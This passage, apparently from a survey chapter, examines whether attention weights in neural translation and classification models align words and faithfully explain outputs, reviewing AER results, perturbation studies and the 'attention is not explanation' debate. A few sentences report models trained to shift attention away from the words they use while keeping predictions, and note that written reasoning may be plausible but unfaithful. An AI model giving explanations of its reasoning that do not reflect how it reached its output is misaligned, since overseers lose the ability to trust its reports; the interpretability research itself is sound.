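| Transformer attention, last layer | No | No | 53.4 | 58.6 | 42.3 |
| Transformer attention, layer 5 | No | No | 33.3 | 36.5 | 28.1 |
| Weights × lengths, next word | No | No | 41.4 | – | – |
| Prediction difference | Yes | No | 38.1 | 44.8 | 34.4 |
| SmoothGrad saliency, Transformer | Yes | No | 36.4 | 43.0 | 29.0 |
| SmoothGrad saliency, recurrent | Yes | No | 31.4 | 36.8 | 23.7 |
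| Weights × lengths, word just read | Yes | No | 25.0 | – | – |
| Shift-Att | Yes | No | 20.9 | 25.7 | 17.9 |
| Optimised attention, 2019 | Yes | Yes | 26.6 | 30.4 | 21.2 |
| Optimised attention, 2020 | Yes | Yes | 21.5 | 25.6 | 17.9 |
| Guided layer, 2020 | Whole sentence | Yes | 16.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 |
| Shift-AET | Yes | Yes | 15.8 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| fast_align | Whole sentence | Separate program | 28.4 | 32.0 | 27.0 |
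| GIZA++ | Whole sentence | Separate program | 18.9 | 20.4 | 18.7 |

Small differences between rows from different papers mean little. For example, Kobayashi and colleagues and Chen, Liu and colleagues both scored plain weights from layer 2 for the word just read, and got 29.8 and 22.7 percent respectively. GIZA++'s score also depends on how the text is prepared, and Chen, Liu and colleagues report a merged AER of 17.8 percent for it.

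Only the rows without new parameters describe the original model. Shift-Att, with a merged AER of 17.9 percent, shows that an ordinary Transformer trained only to translate can align words about as well as GIZA++. These alignments appear in layers and at decoding steps that earlier work had not examined.

A trained module is harder to interpret, since it may have learned to align from the links used to train it. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a small alignment model on fast_align's links, using only the embeddings and states of a frozen translation model as input. Its AER on Chinese–English was 54.5 percent when the translation model was a one-layer Transformer and 38.9 percent when it had six layers, although the training links were the same. The deeper model's states must therefore have contained more alignment information, or at least made it easier to extract.

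Nearly all the good results also depend on knowing the target word. They show which source word corresponds to a known target word, but they don't make the attention weights computed beforehand a better record of how the decoder chose that word.

### Alignment heads in large language models

Many current translation systems are decoder-only language models, which have no separate encoder and so no attention reserved for the source sentence. The source is part of the prompt, and each word of the translation attends to everything before it, including instructions and the translation so far.

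Some heads in these models still align words. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, found heads that map source tokens to target tokens in every language model they studied. These were a small fraction of all heads, and largely the same ones did this across language pairs. Removing them made translation sharply worse, while removing other heads at random had little effect. This is stronger evidence than a low AER, because it shows that the model needs these heads to translate. It doesn't show that each weight measures a source word's influence, because removing a head also removes everything else it does.

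Other work finds that translation depends on a few heads. *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) used path patching, which changes the signal along one route through a network and measures the effect on the output. Some of the heads that mattered for translation were "source heads", which focus on words in the source language. *Disentangling meaning from language in LLM-based machine translation* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) studied whole sentences across 20 translation directions. It found one small set of heads for producing the right language and a different one for preserving the meaning, so attention in these models does more than link words.

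### Timing a simultaneous translation

Some simultaneous speech translation systems use attention as an alignment to decide how much of a draft translation to show while someone is still speaking. AlignAtt, a policy introduced in 2023, finds the source position with the highest attention for each drafted word. If that position is too close to the end of the audio received so far, or beyond it, the system stops and waits for more. Early versions used the attention between decoder and encoder, and one of them was part of the best system in a 2025 competition.

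*AlignAtt4LLM* adapts the policy to a decoder-only model. A speech recogniser transcribes the talk and notes when each word ends. At each update, the language model Gemma drafts up to 16 more tokens of the translation. The program accepts words from left to right until one has its attention peak beyond the completed source words, with a margin of one token. It discards the rest of the draft and tries again when more speech has arrived.

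In English-to-German translation, the attention of the eight chosen heads peaked on the correct source token for 90.4 percent of aligned tokens, compared with 68.5 percent for all 336 of Gemma's heads. GPT-5-mini produced the reference links, so these percentages measure agreement with an automatic aligner.

At a delay of about 2 seconds, the system scored 28.8 BLEU on English–German talks, compared with 22.4 for the organisers' baseline, which was slightly faster. On English–Chinese it scored 36.0, below the baseline's 40.9. The systems differ in more than their timing policy, so neither result measures the quality of the alignment.

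Using all 336 heads instead of the best eight lowered alignment accuracy by 22 points but barely changed translation quality, which went from 0.879 to 0.885 on an automatic scale where higher is better. The delay grew by only a tenth of a second, or nearly two tenths including computing time. The policy uses the alignment only to decide whether the source word has been spoken yet, so an attention peak on the wrong word still leads to the right decision if both words have been spoken or neither has.

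## Whether attention explains the model's output

Attention weights could match human word alignments perfectly and still not explain why a model produced a particular word. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements or human-made labels, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation.

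By this standard, the alignment error rate measures plausibility, because its reference links record how people connect the words. Links from a statistical aligner are no better for testing faithfulness, because the aligner has no access to the translation model's computation. Researchers still confuse plausibility with faithfulness. For example, *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (Mishra, 2024) uses agreement with fast_align to measure how explainable a model's attention is.

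A high attention weight can be plausible without being faithful. A model translating *die Vereinigten Staaten* that has already written *the United* may continue with *States* wherever its attention falls, even if it gives *Staaten* the most weight. Attention can also be faithful when it differs from a conventional alignment. Bahdanau and colleagues' model gave some weight to *man* when it wrote the article in *l'homme*. If that weight affected the choice between *le* and *l'*, it was faithful, although a conventional alignment links *l'* only to *the*. Ghader and Monz attribute the difference between attention and alignment to context words of this kind.

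Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to be unfaithful in some cases, because it simplifies the model. They therefore suggest grading faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no, and asking for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

### Changing the weights of a trained model

To test faithfulness, a researcher can keep a trained model fixed, give the decoder different attention weights at one step, and check whether it still outputs the same word. If it does, the output did not depend on those particular weights.

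In the earlier example, the encoder state for *haben* scores *have*, *saw* and *did* at 4, 0 and 3, and the state for *gesehen* scores them at 0, 4 and 3. With weights of 0.2 on *haben* and 0.8 on *gesehen*, the scores average to 0.8, 3.2 and 3, so the model writes *saw*. With equal weights, they average to 2, 2 and 3, so the model writes *did*. But if the English words so far add 2 points to the score for *saw*, the model writes *saw* with either set of weights. The original heatmap is the same in both cases, but switching to equal weights changes the model's choice of word only in the first.

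In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar ran this test on a recurrent German–English model with a bidirectional encoder. They changed the weights for one output word at a time, so that no change could affect later steps. The model's translations contained 139,465 tokens. Function words such as *the* and *of* made up 68 percent of them, counting punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker. The table shows how often the model kept its original word.

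| Attention weights supplied | Function words kept (%) | Content words kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with the peak on a different word | 33 | 6 |
| Equal for all source words | 53 | 11 |
| Highest weight removed | 52 | 15 |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68 | 21 |
| All weights set to zero | 9 | 0 |
| Everything on the last encoder state | 20 | 2 |
| Everything on the highest-weight state | 71 | 83 |
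| Highest weight kept, the rest spread evenly | 86 | 86 |

About 53 percent of all tokens stayed the same under at least one of the first three changes. Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. They noted that 68 and 21 percent are lower limits, because weights they did not try might have left more words unchanged.

For content words, though, the same table is fairly good evidence that attention explains the output. Removing the highest-weight state changed 85 percent of them, and keeping only that state preserved 83 percent. At least two thirds of content words therefore passed both tests, which means the highest-weight state was both necessary and sufficient for producing them. Equal weights are also a weak counterexample. If a word stays the same under equal weights, that shows only that the exact weights did not matter, not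 that a different source word explains the output.

Moradi and colleagues illustrate their argument with a German sentence ending in *für alle verfügbar machen* ("make available to everyone"). The model put most of its attention on *verfügbar* when it produced *accessible*. When they moved the attention to *alle* (*everyone*) and left none on *verfügbar*, the model still produced *accessible*. But *alle* comes directly before *verfügbar*, and half of the encoder reads from right to left, so the state at *alle* probably contains information about *verfügbar*, which the model may have used. If so, the example shows that the attention weight on a position doesn't measure how much the model relies on the word there, but it doesn't show that the model could produce *accessible* without information from *verfügbar*.

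The results for individual words suggest that attention matters least for some function words and for words that complete common phrases. At least one of the three changes preserved 95 percent of the instances of *'s*, 88 percent of *is* and 82 percent of *the*, but only 42 percent of *this*. The high figures combine all three changes, and using the last encoder state alone preserved mainly end markers and closing punctuation. Among content words, *course* was preserved in 87 percent of cases, *bit* in 88 percent and *states* in 73 percent, probably because *of course*, *a little bit* and *United States* are easy to complete from the preceding English words. *People* was preserved in only 46 percent of cases and *just* in 29 percent.

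The model still produced the end marker in 94 percent of cases when its attention weights were changed. The weights for the last step are therefore a poor guide to why translation models sometimes stop too early and leave out part of the source. Moradi and colleagues suggest that hidden units that track the translation's length determine when the model stops.

### The dispute over classifiers

Their test followed a wider dispute about models that classify text. The dispute began in February 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which examined recurrent models for text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention faithfully explains a model's predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions.

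"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.37 for film reviews and 0.08 to 0.13 for distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts. Ranking words by the effect of removing each one, instead of by gradient, gave similar results. With an encoder that processes each word separately, the gradient averages were about 0.65 in both tasks, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the recurrent encoder, which mixes information between positions.

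As Jain and Wallace acknowledge, Kendall's τ also has the weakness of counting the order of every pair of words, when a long review contains many irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise. But noise alone would not explain why gradients and word removal generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model put the most weight on *waste* and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They found weights that emphasised *was* instead and left the probability at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the probability by a median of 0.006. For each text in their datasets, they then searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that kept the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). They often found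 weights close to the maximum possible distance from the original. In hospital records of patients with diabetes, however, a few words reveal the diagnosis, and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a milder conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, using similar experiments with text classifiers. Higher weights sometimes went with larger effects on the output, but gradients often predicted those effects better. Serrano and Smith described attention as a noisy indicator of importance.

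In August, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as numbers that could be set freely. In the model, a trained network computes the weights, and it might never produce the alternatives that the search found. Finding alternatives was also easy, because an average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which left 179 weights to adjust while preserving a single probability. Finally, they argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

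Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore asked whether the classifiers needed attention at all, and trained versions that always gave every word an equal weight. They also trained a complete adversarial model for each of four tasks. Its training rewarded it for matching the original model's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

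Such a model has to use one set of parameters for all texts, so its attention weights cannot be tuned to each text separately. To test whether these weights were as informative as the original ones, the researchers gave each set to a simple classifier that processes each word without information from its neighbours. The table gives F1 scores, where higher is better.

| Task | Original model | Trained with equal weights | Simple classifier, equal weights | Simple classifier, original weights | Simple classifier, adversary's weights |
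|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Sentences about films | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

The classifiers for news and sport hardly benefited from attention, so changing their attention weights was a poor test of whether attention explains predictions in models that depend on it. This weakens some of Jain and Wallace's most striking results, including the very low correlations for hockey and baseball.

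The results on film reviews partly support both sides. The adversary scored 0.905, as good as the original, with very different weights, so a real model can reach the same predictions with a different heatmap. But the simple classifier scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.905 with the original ones. The original weights evidently pick out words that indicate whether a review is positive. This doesn't prove that the original model relied on those words, because the test measures how useful the weights are to another model.

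Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that alternative weights exist and that researchers looking for a single faithful explanation should be cautious. They disagreed with Jain and Wallace mainly about what would count as a refutation. Jain and Wallace thought another set of weights for the same text was enough, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted another trained model. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), researchers then tried to make attention more faithful, for example by concentrating it on fewer words, while Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone needed attention to explain a model's output when saliency methods already existed.

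### What carries over to translation

Jain and Wallace left translation for later work and thought that people care more about explanations in classification. One of their findings probably applies to translation too, because recurrent translation models use the same kind of encoder, and the encoder state that receives weight at one position can contain information from words at other positions.

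The finding that attention weights can be changed with little effect on the output does not carry over so well to translation. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared tasks by making all the weights equal, either in both training and testing or only in testing, and by shuffling the weights of trained models. The first two rows below give accuracy in percent, and the last gives BLEU. The translation data are English–German image captions.

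| Task | Original | Equal in training and testing | Equal only in testing | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| Translation | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models compute attention. A film-review classifier scores each word by comparing its encoder state with a fixed vector, so attention only makes some words count more than others. A translation model compares each encoder state with a decoder state that changes at every step. If the weights are all equal, the decoder receives the same context vector at every step, so the vector can't indicate which part of the source to translate next.

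The collapse to 1.9 BLEU exaggerates how much each word depends on its own weights, because one wrong word can disturb all the words after it. Moradi and colleagues avoided this by changing the weights at one step at a time, and found that equal weights preserved about half of the function words. They counted a word as preserved if it remained the model's first choice, even if its probability had fallen a lot, which is a looser criterion than Jain and Wallace's.

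A large drop in BLEU after the weights are shuffled shows that a translation model depends on its attention as a whole. That dependence is necessary for the weights to explain the output, but not sufficient, because the highest weight may still fall on the wrong word. In Edinburgh's German–English model, the attention weights appeared to be off by one position, so the heatmap highlighted the wrong words. Shuffling those weights would presumably have ruined the translations as well.

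Training can also move attention away from aligned words with little loss in translation quality. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) reduced the share of attention on aligned words from 20.6 to 7.0 percent, while BLEU fell only from 24.4 to 23.7.

In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) scored faithfulness by altering the attention weights that were crucial for a prediction and counting the attention as faithful if the prediction changed. They then added a training objective that rewards such changes, and it improved the score. Unlike alignment supervision, which rewards plausible-looking weights, this objective rewards a model for depending on its weights, whatever they look like.

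### Attention to the end of the source sentence

Transformer attention that looks wrong may still be informative. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied a six-layer German–English model on the 508 RWTH pairs. Many of its alignment errors came from attention to the end marker or the final full stop of the source sentence. They argue that the model uses these tokens to control how much it relies on the source versus the English words already written.

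Their explanation depends on how a Transformer layer combines the two. It adds the result of attention to the decoder's own representation s:

new representation = s + Σⱼ αⱼ f(hⱼ)

The vector f(hⱼ) for the end marker had a length of almost zero, and it was also very short in the Transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues studied. Suppose its length is 3 for *gesehen* and 0 for the end marker. A weight of 0.9 on *gesehen* and 0.1 on the end marker adds a vector of length 2.7 to s. If the weights are swapped, the length is only 0.3, and the layer passes on s almost unchanged. The layer therefore takes little from the source when it attends mostly to the end marker.

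Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model five times from different random starting points. In one run, the model used the full stop for this purpose instead of the end marker, so the pattern does not depend on a particular token. They also found that the encoder states of these tokens pointed away from those of all the other words, and suspected that these states contain very little information about the sentence.

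To measure how much the model relied on the source and on the English words written so far, the researchers repeatedly added a little random noise to the embeddings of first one, then the other, and recorded how much the probability of the next word varied. In a sentence that begins *Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen*, the probability of *gentlemen* depended largely on the earlier English words, especially *ladies*, according to gradients. The model also predicted *by* mainly from the preceding *begin*. It produced the name *Burtone* in three pieces, predicting the first almost entirely from the source and the later ones also from the pieces before them. Where the model relied heavily on the English words, attention to the final tokens was usually high too, and the vector that attention added was short.

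This is a sensible account of one sentence, but the evidence for the whole test set is less direct. Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted how often words of each class had more than half of their attention on the final tokens. This was true of 49 percent of prepositions, 34 percent of particles, 24 percent of nouns, 12 percent of verbs, 9 percent of determiners and 5 percent of auxiliaries. They took this as support for their account, arguing that prepositions and particles depend more on context than verbs or determiners do.

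However, the figures for determiners and auxiliaries fit this explanation poorly. Moradi and colleagues found that the model usually still produces *the* and *is* when its attention is changed, which suggests that the preceding English largely determines these words. If attention to the final tokens signalled such reliance, it should be high for these words. The two studies used different kinds of model, so the mismatch doesn't refute the explanation, but word classes are a poor substitute for measuring how much each word depends on the preceding English. Ferrando and colleagues provided better support a year later, when they found that decoder layers depended more on the preceding English when they gave more attention to the end marker.

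Both findings are correlations. Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the final tokens when they extracted alignments, which lowered AER from 47.7 to 39.3 percent for the next word and from 29.8 to 23.5 percent for the word just read, so the remaining weights must still be somewhat higher on the right source words. But the model did not translate with these altered weights. A direct test would move attention from the end marker to *Kollegen* while the model generates *gentlemen*, then repeat the noise measurements. If the account is right, *gentlemen* should become more sensitive to the source and less sensitive to *ladies*.

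Even if the account is correct, the weights explain only part of the prediction. They show how much one layer takes from the source, but not which English word the model relied on instead. Lower layers have also added source information to s, so a layer that attends to the end marker can still use the source indirectly. Someone reading a heatmap needs to know that the end marker's vector is close to zero before interpreting attention to it. Attention to a full stop in a recurrent model could mean something quite different.

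### Recent evidence from speech

Papi and colleagues made a larger comparison between attention and the effects of changing the input, using speech models and 20,000 copies of each recording with parts blanked out. When they averaged attention over decoder layers, its correlation with these effects ranged from about 0.49 to 0.63 across models and languages. They describe this as attention accounting for 49 to 63 percent of the input's relevance. But in a linear relation, the share of variance accounted for is the square of the correlation, which here is only 24 to 40 percent. For measurements on the encoder states, squaring reduces their 52 to 75 percent to 27 to 56 percent.

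Papi and colleagues also tested how well each explanation identifies the audio that matters. They removed the highest-ranked moments in steps of 5 percent and measured how quickly an English speech recogniser's errors increased. A faster increase gave a higher score. Attention scored 41.2, and the measurements from blanked-out audio scored 91.3. Most of that gap arises because the measurements also distinguish between sound frequencies, which attention cannot do. In a fairer comparison, the measurements were reduced to one value per moment and scored 52.9, still 11.7 points higher than attention.

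The correlation depended heavily on the choice of attention weights. In the same recogniser, the average of the first decoder layer's heads had a correlation of 0.11 with the audio measurements, while the average of the last layer's eight heads reached 0.59. No single head in any layer exceeded about 0.52. Attention was also much faster to obtain. Transcribing the test set took about two and a half minutes, while measuring the effects of blanking out audio took about 27 hours.

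Part of the correlation may also come from timing alone. A transcript follows the order of the speech, so any score that moves steadily through the recording would partly agree with the measurements. Timing matters less in translation between languages with different word orders, which is consistent with the lower correlations for speech translation from English into Italian (about 0.55, compared with 0.62 to 0.63 for English recognition in the same models).

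The same question applies to readable traces other than heatmaps, such as a model's written reasoning or a verbal description of its internal activity. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. Its training rewards text that resembles those explanations, so its output may be highly plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. As with attention, testing faithfulness would require changing something in the model or its input and checking whether the explanation correctly predicts the effect.
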